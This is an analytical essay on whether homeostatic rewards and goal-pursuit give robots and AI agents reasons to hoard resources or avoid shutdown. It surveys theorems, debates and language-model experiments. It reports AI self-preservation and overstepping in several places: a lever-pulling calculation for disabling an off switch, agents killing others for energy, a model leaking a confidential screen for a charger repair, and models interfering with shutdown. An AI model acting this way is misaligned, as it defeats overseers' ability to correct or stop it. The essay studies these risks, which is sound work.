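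Subtracting points equal to a robot's drive at every step seems similar but produces very different behaviour. The losses end when the robot stops, so a robot with no charger in reach scores better by draining its battery quickly. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several homeostatic rewards and found that the change in drive worked best.

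### What agents learned

Agents with this reward can learn to act before any deficit appears. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, a cue came before a forced drop in body temperature, as a signal might come before an alcohol injection in a rat experiment. The agent learned to warm itself when the cue appeared, which reduced the later drop. When the cue came without the drop, the agent overheated. A robot could likewise learn to charge before a regular power cut.

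Keramati and Gutkin also argue that a learner can avoid fatal extremes without experiencing them. They simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point and moved one unit up or down at every step. Over 1,500 steps, no agent got more than 61 units away. This is only limited evidence that a robot would be safe. If the fatal limit had been 50 units, at least one agent would have died. The agents could also move back towards the set point at any step, while a robot far from its charger keeps losing charge until it gets there.

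Naoto Yoshida, who studied with Doya according to his website *Verum factum*, has combined the theory with deep learning. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews the results. Simulated agents learned to move as a side effect of regulating their internal states, since they had to travel to reach food. Some worked from camera images and controlled their joints directly. The review also cites a 2024 study by Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi as evidence that the method works on real robots, but it gives no survival times or failure rates for those robots.

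Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, describes a small test that makes failures easy to see. A simulated agent could rest or try one of three places, only one of which had food. Trying the right place produced food nine times in ten, and the food moved about once every 100 steps. Each step used 0.05 units of energy, and a meal added 0.12. The set point was zero, and the agent died if its energy reached 1 unit above or below it.

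An agent could die from overeating as well as from starvation. An agent that stopped eating at the set point would die after 20 steps, while one that ate at every opportunity would die after about 17. To hold its energy steady, an agent had to choose the food slightly less than half the time.

An agent that received only its energy level did not survive for long, except when the food stayed in one place. Yoshida then added the agent's last action to its input and gave it a network that could remember earlier steps. It survived longer and learned to search when the food moved. It did better still with its last four energy readings instead of one, probably because the reward depends on a change between readings. A comparison agent that received the reward as an input learned fastest and soon reached the 2,000-step limit. The reward was based on the same drive in every case, so the failures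 came from what the agents could sense and remember.

The theory usually assumes that an agent can read its internal state accurately. *Neural Associative Skill Memories for safer robotics and modelling human sensorimotor repertoires* contrasts this with the view that a brain has to infer the state of its body from noisy signals. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters which of its needs an agent attends to when its ability to sense them is limited. Their agent used active inference, which means it planned actions that it expected to bring its body close to preferred levels, rather than learning from rewards.

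The agent had to find food and water on a six-by-six grid and survive for 60 steps, and it would die within a few steps of running short of either. When it sensed all its internal signals with 65 per cent accuracy, it survived 20 per cent of its trials. When it sensed its most urgent need with 90 per cent accuracy and the others with 57 per cent, it survived 41 per cent. Focusing on the least urgent need was worse than sensing them all equally well. Even an agent with a correct model of the grid survived only about two-thirds of its trials.

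Battery level can also affect learning without being the reward. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) gives navigating agents a motivational signal, which is a weighted sum of the missing fraction of the battery and the fraction of mission time used up. As either fraction rises, the signal changes how the agents learn and decide. The signal measures charge only as a shortage from full, so it cannot represent overcharging.

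### Do set points keep a drive modest?

A robot rewarded for every unit of charge can always earn more by gathering more. The main argument that set points limit hoarding is that they remove this incentive. Once the robot in the example has 100 units, extra charge doesn't improve its score, and the total reward it can earn in its lifetime is limited.

How the drive is defined affects what the robot does with surplus charge. With the squared distance, a robot at 110 would earn 100 points by wasting 10 units. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) distinguishes this from a drive that counts only shortages, which gives a well-fed agent no reason to make itself hungrier. Neither version rewards storing extra charge in the battery. The one-sided version seems more sensible for a robot, unless overcharging damages the battery.

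But the set point applies only to the charge in the robot's battery, so a robot could still have reason to hoard spare batteries. Storing them would not change its present drive, but it would reduce the drive it can expect during a future power cut. Keramati and Gutkin's agent did something similar when it warmed itself in advance. The incentive is stronger if a low charge also makes the robot slower or clumsier. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses the term "vulnerability" for this effect, where an agent finds it harder to look after itself as its condition gets worse.

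A robot could also try to make it more certain that it will stay at its set point. Yoshida (2018), in *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, redefines the goal of homeostasis as maximising the probability of surviving many steps. That probability can nearly always be raised a little, so a robot with this goal could keep adding safeguards. Robohub's *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* gives a harmless example from a related method, in which an agent exposed to changing weather can build a house to make its situation more predictable. A robot might get similar security by keeping other robots away from the charger.

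Defenders of set points can reply that each safeguard is worth less than the one before. Suppose a robot has a 10 per cent chance of running flat, with a penalty of 10,000 points if it does. If each safeguard cuts the remaining risk by nine-tenths, the first is worth 900 points, the second 90 and the third 9. If building each one also uses charge worth 50 points, the robot will build two and stop. For a robot rewarded for every unit of charge, a tenth spare battery is worth as much as the first, so it has no such stopping point.

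Discounting also supports the defenders' case, because a distant power cut would justify very little preparation. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 10,000 points 500 steps away counts for only about 66 points now.

A set point does reduce the incentive to hoard, but this reply also depends on the designer making sure that precautions have a drawback and that the robot does not plan too far ahead. If the robot loses nothing by stacking another battery, even a gain of a hundredth of a point is reason to do it. If the designer sets γ very close to 1, distant shortages matter again.

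The experiments provide little evidence about which side is right, because the agents had hardly any opportunity to hoard. When a Cyber Rodent captured a battery, its energy level rose immediately and the battery reappeared elsewhere in the arena. Yoshida's agent could not save food for later. A better test would give agents a place to store batteries, vary how often the power supply fails, and count the spare batteries they keep.

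A simple reward can also produce complex behaviour. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* reports that agents can keep acquiring new skills from homeostatic rewards alone. A set point limits an agent only if the agent keeps to it, and language models, for example, do not always do so.

Adding any other reward weakens the limit further. During the review of Keramati and Gutkin's paper at eLife, someone objected that obesity and drug-taking violate homeostasis. The published paper models overeating by adding a bonus T for tasty food:

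r = D(before) − D(after) + T.

Their simulated agent then settled above its set point. A robot that earned a 500-point bonus for each successful docking would overcharge in the same way, because charging from 100 to 120 would bring in 500 − 400 = 100 points.

A robot that earns points only for holding its charge at 100 does best by staying on the charger all day, so a useful robot needs some additional reward. If its owner also gives it points for delivering parcels, it has a reason to leave. But if someone then switches it off when its charge is at 100, it misses out on the points for every parcel it could still have delivered, and the set point on its charge doesn't limit that loss.

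## Why a learner may come to keep itself running: the argument and the theorems

A robot misses points when someone switches it off, and this loss is the basis of a general argument that a machine can come to protect itself without any designer intending it. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will try to avoid harm and acquire resources, even if their goals are harmless. Omohundro used the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, help with so many final goals that agents with very different goals are likely to share them.

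The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador take the opposite view. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), they argue that AI never had to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct. In their view, animals protect themselves because natural selection built them to, and a machine will do so only if someone builds that in.

### The coffee robot

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered LeCun in a Facebook thread, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Russell described a toy problem in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. He said that, however small the risk of a shutdown, the best policy always includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct.

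That is true if pressing the button has no downside. If pressing it delays the coffee by one step, and each step of delay reduces the coffee's value by 10 per cent, the robot should press it only when the chance of a shutdown is above 10 per cent. Zador made the related objection that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate, and that a robot strong enough to ignore retaliation could protect itself in countless other ways, such as putting a force field round its off switch. Russell replied that we should also avoid a robot that nobody can switch off. Zador's objection is therefore a good one to the prediction that robots would attack people, but not to the prediction that they would avoid shutdown.

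LeCun replied that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. That is correct for a single errand, but people are most likely to want to stop a robot in the middle of one, and a robot with an ongoing job never finishes. His main argument was that designers would have to be remarkably foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, or without a way to add new ones later. He compared doing so to building a car without brakes.

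By this point the two sides disagreed mainly about whether designers would reliably remove the incentive, and less about whether it exists. LeCun said that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. He saw this as a normal correction, while Russell saw it as evidence that competent people had given a powerful system the wrong objective. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, but that Russell was not.

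*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that the evolutionary objection often ignores the instrumental argument, which does not depend on machines resembling humans. It also describes a stronger version of the objection, which helps LeCun's side. Evolution was not aimed at producing creatures that do not seek power, but engineers can try to build such machines, and this may turn out not to be very hard. LeCun also said that engineers can edit a machine's objective directly, which nobody can do to a person.

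He also argued that an instrumental sub-goal influences behaviour much less than a hardwired one, and that AI systems in 2019 did not pursue objectives once they were in use. They had been optimised during training, and in use they only carried out what they had learned. The evolved Khepera robot fits that description, since it went to the lamp when its battery was low, even if the charger was elsewhere. The description fits less well now that language models plan how to carry out long tasks.

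Russell's side can also cite the Khepera, because its score rewarded fast driving and not survival. LeCun could reply that the robots evolved, which is the history he was talking about. But repeated selection by a score is what mattered in that history, and training by reward does that too.

### A charger five steps away

The instrumental argument depends on how much future reward counts. Suppose a robot has enough charge for five steps. It can work where it is, earning 1 point per step until the battery is empty, or it can spend the five steps driving to a charger and earn nothing on the way. The charger instantly gives it enough charge for 50 steps of work, which it can do there. It cannot recharge again.

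As in homeostatic learning, each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ. Working now is worth

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ = (1 − γ⁵) / (1 − γ),

and recharging first is worth

γ⁵ × (1 − γ⁵⁰) / (1 − γ).

Unless γ is close to 1, γ⁵⁰ is tiny, so recharging is better when γ⁵ is more than about one half, which means γ is above about 0.87.

| γ | Work until the battery is empty | Recharge first |
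|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 37.6 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 5 | 50 |

The robot gets no reward for having charge, and its work is the same in every row, so whether the best policy includes a trip to the charger depends entirely on γ. "Almost any goal gives a reason to stay in operation" is therefore too strong as a claim about behaviour, because acting on that reason can lose the robot more reward than it gains.

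### When an operator, not the battery, stops the robot

Suppose instead that the robot has a full battery, but an operator will switch it off after five steps. A lever five steps away disables the switch, and pulling it would allow 50 more steps of work. The calculation is the same as for an empty battery, because the reward does not distinguish between running out of charge and being switched off by a person. At γ = 0.9, disabling the switch is worth 5.9 points and working until the shutdown is worth 4.1.

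But most robots have no such lever, just as the Khepera had no way to delay its step limit. A robot that learns by trial and error can develop the habit only if it pulled the lever during training and earned more reward as a result. A robot that plans ahead could choose the lever without having tried it, but only if it can predict both the shutdown and the lever's effect. Batteries run down in every training run, while an engineer can easily leave out a lever that disables the off switch.

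Unlike a battery, an operator can also react to what the robot does. If the operator notices the broken switch and cuts the power some other way, the robot has wasted five steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, pulling the lever is worthwhile only if it works more than about 70 per cent of the time. Without discounting, it breaks even at 10 per cent.

LeCun's safeguard would be a penalty for touching the lever. At γ = 0.9, a penalty worth about 1.8 points at the start is enough to make leaving the lever alone the better choice. Without discounting, the penalty has to be more than 45 points, and this minimum grows with the work the robot stands to lose. The penalty also covers only the lever. Richard Mallah, who took part in the 2019 thread, objected that there are too many such exceptions for anyone to write each one into an objective.

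### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Russell's coffee robot has one goal, and a critic can answer that a sensible designer would choose a different one. Several researchers have therefore tried to prove results about goals in general. Benson-Tilsen and Soares found the existing arguments compelling but mainly philosophical, so they offered an early formal model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper studies optimal policies, which earn the highest possible reward, in worlds with a fixed list of states and known rules for moving between them.

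In a simple example of the argument, a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a hallway that leads to three rooms, in any of which it can stay forever. Each of the four final states, including "off", has a different reward, and only the long-run average reward counts. There are 24 ways to assign four rewards to four states. "Off" gets the highest reward in 6 of them and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18, so staying on is optimal three times as often as switching off. With nine rooms, the ratio would be nine to one.

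If an assignment of rewards makes "off" the best state, swapping the reward for "off" with that of any room produces an assignment that favours staying on. There are three rooms and only one "off", so most assignments favour staying on, even without assuming that "off" is bad. Turner and colleagues use this kind of symmetry to prove that in many environments where an agent can be shut down or destroyed, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

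They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the most discounted reward an agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, and the average covers many reward functions. The factor in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, because an agent there can only collect that state's reward. The hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three such numbers.

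A robot that enters the hallway "seeks power" in the technical sense even if all it does afterwards is sit in a room. The hallway's advantage disappears if γ is zero, because only the next state's reward then counts, and the hallway and "off" are equally likely to have the higher one.

### Do trained robots fit the theorem?

Turner and colleagues left learned policies to later work. Trained robots are rarely optimal. Even after 240 generations, the Khepera's network missed the charger from some starting points. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to decision-making that is far from optimal. They found that the result depends on whether a procedure is "retargetable", meaning that changing its target changes what it chooses. If training can steer a robot to any of the three rooms as easily as to "off", most targets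 lead to a room.

The extension is so broad that it even covers some random choices. A robot that picks one of the four futures by rolling a die also stays on three times in four. It would be odd to call this a drive to avoid shutdown, since the robot would do nothing to overcome an obstacle. The counting results describe where agents tend to end up, but not whether they would act to stay on when circumstances change, which a drive also involves.

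A more damaging objection is that nobody picks a robot's goal by shuffling rewards among states. The maker of a vacuum robot may reward it for being docked and silent at night, and no one would expect the maker to reward it for standing in the bathroom instead. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that power depends on which goals are included. If the only rewarded state is "off", their formula gives "off" the greatest power. Their theorem concerns most rearrangements of the rewards, so anyone who applies it to a real robot must also assume that the rearrangements are about equally likely.

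The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that the leading theorems do not establish that artificial agents are likely to disempower people. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are random, and finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later. This supports part of the instrumental argument, but Gallow concludes that such biases give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

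*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that the claim may be of little use in predicting what a particular agent will do. Predictions based on it become more reliable if the agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. By that standard, household robots are a poor case for the theorems. One more hour of battery life helps with some tasks and not others, and the trip to the charger takes time and energy.

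Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give the best reply to the objection about shuffled goals. They consider only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent has learned one of these. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down.

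If a delivery robot trains in a building without an off switch, its rewards determine how much a delivered parcel is worth, but not the value of being off or of being in places it has never visited. Many goals fit the training equally well and differ only in those undetermined values. The counting argument then applies to those values, so the designer can no longer answer it by pointing to the careful choice of reward for parcels.

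This is an improvement, but it still requires an assumption about how likely each of the remaining goals is. Training might favour simple goals, for instance, and a simple goal might give no value to anything outside the building. The proof also assumes that training produces an agent with a goal, whereas the Khepera's behaviour was closer to a habit. It does suggest the precaution of including shutdowns in training and rewarding the robot for accepting them, so that fewer goals that favour resistance fit the data.

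### Making the future count for less

A designer can weaken the incentive to stay on by lowering γ. With γ at 0.9, the robot in the charger example would not give up its remaining work for a trip of more than 6 steps, even if a recharge lasted forever. With γ at 0.99, the limit would be 68 steps.

Discounting affects useful and unwelcome self-maintenance equally. At γ = 0.8, the robot leaves the lever alone but also works until its battery is empty, five steps from a charger. Limiting the length of a scored run, as the cap on each Khepera's life does, has the same drawback. An energy constraint or threshold rule can separate the two cases, so that a robot recharges reliably and also accepts being switched off, because the robot then doesn't need a long-term reward to make it recharge.

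### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

The Mars rovers hand control back to people after a fault because programmers wrote that response. A robot that learns may instead start avoiding places where people interrupt it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, describes a robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry them in from outside. Carrying is more important and earns more reward, but when it rains, a person stops the robot and brings it in. If carrying earns 10 points an hour and sorting earns 6, but rain interrupts half the carrying, carrying averages only 5. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted it outside on dry days.

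Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do when nobody interrupts. Whether a learner has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move that estimate towards a target. If r is the reward just received and s′ is the new situation, the targets are:

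- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q among the actions available in s′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action the robot actually takes in s′)

An interruption changes the action the robot takes, so it affects Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's. For example, an operator might make a robot turn back halfway along a corridor on half of its trips. Continuing from the halfway point is worth 10 points, turning back is worth 2, steps earn no reward, and γ is 0.9. Q-learning values entering the corridor at 0.9 × 10 = 9, while Sarsa averages the two outcomes and values it at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. If another route with no operator is worth 7, the Q-learning robot keeps using the corridor and the Sarsa robot switches to the other route.

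The Sarsa robot avoids the corridor because it has learned a lower value for it. To an onlooker it seems to be dodging its operator, but it has no concept of an operator. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa makes it safely interruptible as well.

Q-learning's advantage depends on how the software records the interruption. In the example, the operator imposes an action and learning continues. If the operator instead cuts the power, and the software records this as the end of the run with no further reward, Q-learning treats it like any other bad outcome. Going on from the halfway point is then worth only 5 on average and entering the corridor is worth 4.5, so the Q-learning robot avoids the operator too. Training data usually records a flat battery in the same way, and the designer wants the robot to learn to avoid a flat battery but not to avoid being switched off.

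The operator must also let the robot through often enough for it to learn what lies beyond. Even a safely interruptible robot has no reason to protect its off switch, and may break the switch if it is in the way of a parcel.

### A robot that does not know what its owner wants

Russell proposes that we stop giving machines fixed objectives and leave them uncertain about what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell modelled a simple case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to its owner. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the owner to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

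If the robot assigns a 60 per cent probability to U being +10 and a 40 per cent probability to U being −10, acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the owner knows U and chooses sensibly, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the owner allows the action when U is +10 and stops it when U is −10. The robot therefore does best by leaving the off switch working.

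Unlike a penalty on levers, this solution lets the robot benefit from the switch. It also distinguishes running out of charge from being switched off by an operator. A person reaching for the switch is evidence that the robot's plan is bad, but a flat battery contains no information about what the owner wants, so the robot can recharge as usual.

The result weakens if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot does better by acting at once when the error rate is above 40 per cent. The result also weakens as the robot becomes more certain. A robot that is sure that U is +10 gains nothing by waiting, and it loses by waiting if the owner might wrongly switch it off. Owners most need to stop a robot that is confident and mistaken, but in this game such a robot has no reason to let them.

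Most robots that learn from reward don't fit the model. The Cyber Rodents, for example, received a fixed reward for each battery and were not trying to work out what their designers wanted. To deal with mistaken objectives, LeCun proposes making objectives easy to change, including a part that people could train by interacting with the machine. But the machine would have to let people change its objective, which raises the same question as whether it would let them switch it off.

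### Why varied training may favour general strategies

None of these arguments explains when training would produce a general tendency to stay in operation rather than separate habits that each work in one place. *Physics of RL*, a post on the dynamics of reinforcement learning, suggests that the variety of the training matters. It uses a toy mathematical model of a system that trains in many environments. In each attempt, the system either reasons about what will earn reward or uses a skill specific to that environment. Whichever approach earns more reward becomes more common, and each improves with practice.

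In a single environment, a learner can come to rely on reasoning about reward if this works better than the local skill from the start or improves faster. Otherwise it comes to rely on the local skill. Adding environments favors reasoning about reward if that reasoning carries over from one to another better than local skills do. In the model, even a system that hardly ever reasons about reward at first ends up doing so most of the time if its training is varied enough.

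The same logic can apply to recharging. If a robot's 10,000 training runs are split evenly among 10 buildings, each with its own kind of charger, it can practice a habit that suits one building in 1,000 runs. With 1,000 buildings, it can practice that habit in only 10 runs. In both cases, it can practice finding out what supplies power and going there in all 10,000 runs. Seth's simulated Kheperas are a small-scale parallel, since only those that evolved in a predictable arena relied on a fixed routine.

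*Physics of RL* notes that its reasoning could also apply to instrumental power-seeking, but calls some of its assumptions unrealistic. For example, its model assumes that getting better at a local skill doesn't help an attempt that reasons about reward. As one reader pointed out, the model also leaves out the difficulty of learning a general strategy.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, aims to replace such qualitative arguments with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The framework is meant to help developers identify which pressures spread an unwanted trait, so that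 they can change the training itself.

Experiments on whether training makes language models seek reward have had mixed results. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of one model that their grader preferred one thing and their users or developers preferred another. Versions from later in training followed the grader's preference more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to test the prediction about variety. Even a model that does seek reward has a reason to keep running only if it expects to get more reward by doing so.

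## Language models given a battery

A language model learns to continue text, most of it written by people, and its developers then train it to follow instructions. It can therefore write fluently about hunger, death and flat batteries before anyone connects it to a robot. This ability, which Elsie and the Khepera lacked, makes a language model's behaviour harder to interpret. A dramatic message about a failing battery might come from a self-maintenance drive, or the model might be repeating what people write about robots.

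### Stuck at 19 per cent

In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot in an office. The robot had to find a delivery, work out which bag held the butter and bring it to someone. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent of its trials, while people steering the same robot completed 95 per cent.

The model controlled the robot through tools instead of driving the motors directly. In each loop it received images and readings, wrote some reasoning and picked one tool. The tools let it drive a set distance, take a photo, send a message, check the battery level or dock, among other things. The robot had its own docking routine, as a vacuum robot does, so the model only had to call it.

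The tasks and instructions could give the model a reason to recharge without any drive of its own. One task included an order to go back and charge, and another counted as complete only if the robot docked at the end. The standing instructions also required an idle robot to put itself in the best position to help later, and a charged robot is better able to help than one with a flat battery.

During early development, the dock malfunctioned while the battery was running down. Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model controlling the robot, repeatedly received the same order to redock. In its first, sensible replies, it reported that the battery was at 19 per cent and not charging, and suggested that someone check the dock's power and clear any obstacles.

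By the 21st loop, the model was generating announcements of a system meltdown and lines from the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It then generated a mock therapy session for a robot with docking anxiety, a one-robot play, and a musical with invented reviews. Sharrock and colleagues report pages of this exaggerated language, but they do not report any unusual movements.

The battery readings make it doubtful that falling charge caused the escalation. The model reported 19 per cent and 14.11 volts in its second reply and again in the musical, at loop 25. The number of failed attempts had risen in between. The same order might have produced similar text if it had failed 25 times for a reason unrelated to energy. Researchers could test this by giving the robot a full battery and blocking its way with a jammed door.

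Sharrock and colleagues could not recreate the outburst in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt, but produced nothing like the musical.

The robot was also poor at avoiding damage. In 1962, Mod I had used four floor sensors to avoid falling down stairs, but the models steered this robot down stairs until the developers told them that it had wheels. Even then, one model drove it off the edge of some stairs while moving closer to photograph them to warn people.

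### A charger repair in exchange for a secret

The docking failure prompted Sharrock and colleagues to design a deliberate test. They ran the battery low, made the model believe its charger was broken, and offered to fix the charger if the model did something it shouldn't. In one version, they asked for a picture of a laptop screen showing a confidential list of staff about to lose their jobs.

Sharrock and colleagues print two exchanges, one with Claude Opus 4.1 and one with GPT-5. Claude sent the picture. They concede that Claude may not have understood that the document was confidential, and its message described the screen as an email inbox. GPT-5 declined to share what was on the screen, but when the person offered to come and close the laptop, GPT-5 described where the laptop was.

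Neither exchange is good evidence that a low battery made a model break a rule. Sharrock and colleagues report no comparison with a full battery, so Claude might have sent the same picture at any charge. Neither exchange, as printed, includes the offer of a repair. GPT-5 finished by saying that it would go to the dock to recharge, which makes little sense if it believed the dock was broken. It is also arguably right to tell a colleague where to find an open laptop so that he can close it.

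### Agents that die at zero energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) ran language models as agents on a simulated 30-by-30 grid based on Sugarscape, a 1990s model of societies competing for food. Moving used 2 units of energy, standing still used 1, and each energy source supplied 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

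In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. An agent could survive for about 20 steps by standing still, and taking the other's energy could at most double that. In a separate test, the agents' task was to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. The route crossed a poison area, and the prompt included a warning that an agent stepping on it would die soon.

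| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Went north through poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |

When the path was safe, every model except GPT-4o mini went north in all its runs. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives models survival heuristics, which appear under pressure.

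These results are much weaker evidence than they look, because each rate seems to come from only six runs. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported averages and spreads for shared energy are also consistent with exactly six runs. GPT-4o's fall from 83 to 17 per cent would then mean five attacks in six runs became one in six. If calling the simulation a game had made no difference, six attacks in twelve runs would split at least this unevenly about 8 per cent of the time. This was also the largest change among eight models, which makes chance a more plausible explanation.

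The attack prompt also steered the agents towards a certain kind of story. In it, Masumori and Ikegami told the agents that they would die without energy and could "attack and kill" others to get it. They gave the agents no other purpose and asked for their "thoughts and feelings". They tried milder wording for the attack, with similar results, but do not report removing the request for feelings or giving the agents something else to do.

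It is also unclear whether agents that failed to get the treasure refused to cross the poison or died on the way. The models that always complied advanced fewer than 7 steps on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so they probably died about halfway. Masumori and Ikegami counted sideways moves near the poison as hesitation, but an agent looking for a way around it would make the same moves.

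If one survival drive caused both results, the same models should have attacked and avoided the poison. Only GPT-4o fits this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its runs and always walked into the poison, while GPT-4.1 mini never attacked and usually avoided the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in five out of six runs. Masumori and Ikegami treat this as a survival strategy that favours the group, but a definition of survival strategy that covers both killing a neighbour and feeding it predicts very little about what a model will do.

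Newer simulations have kept the energy rules and given agents more to do. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents know how much energy and lifetime they have left, and two agents reportedly quarreled after repeated thefts of energy. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents lose energy for every token, or fragment of text, that they produce, so an agent trying to last would have a reason to write less. The larger models generally used up their energy fastest, even when the experimenters removed an extra energy deduction for model size. This doesn't prove that they were indifferent to running out, because an agent that wrote a lot could still do well by solving valuable jobs. But it suggests that telling a model that writing uses energy is not enough to make the model use it sparingly.

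### Keeping a level steady

A language model in charge of a battery would also have to stop charging at the right level. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether models can hold a quantity at a target of 100. At each step, the model chose how much to consume, and the level also moved up or down at random. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ten times each, for 100 steps per run.

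Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to regulate. With two independent quantities, they often did well at first and then let one grow far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved correctly for seven steps before it began to overconsume the second resource. Later it raised the amount it consumed by 5 almost every time, from 15 to 20 to 25 and eventually 325. The second quantity finished nearly 11,000 above its target, while the first was only 3 above.

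Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the model may have been continuing the pattern of its own recent answers, or defaulting to treating more as better. They also suggest that training that simply adds up different rewards may have taught it to neglect one goal for another. The steady steps of 5 fit the first explanation well. Claude Sonnet 3.5's outburst does too, since the model had its earlier replies in its context and each new one was a variation on them.

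These failures are poor evidence for a drive to accumulate energy, even though they look like hoarding. The model did not benefit from the resource, and an agent that hoarded energy to survive should also have overshot when it had only one quantity to manage. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also set out to collect examples of failure and give no overall failure rates. Both models date from 2024. For a robot, the practical solution is a charger that stops at a fixed level, regardless of the model's output.

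### Models that do not stop when told to

Several groups have tested what language models do when a person, not a flat battery, is about to stop them.

Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes a robot dog that patrolled a room under a language model's control. After seeing a person press a shutdown button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few to tell whether the real robot differed from the simulated one, since 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made resistance less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

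The same organisation ran a much larger study without a robot. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report more than 100,000 trials in which 13 models faced shutdown in the middle of a simple task. The models differed greatly, and some interfered with the shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time despite an instruction not to. How often they interfered also depended on the wording of that instruction and its position in the prompt.

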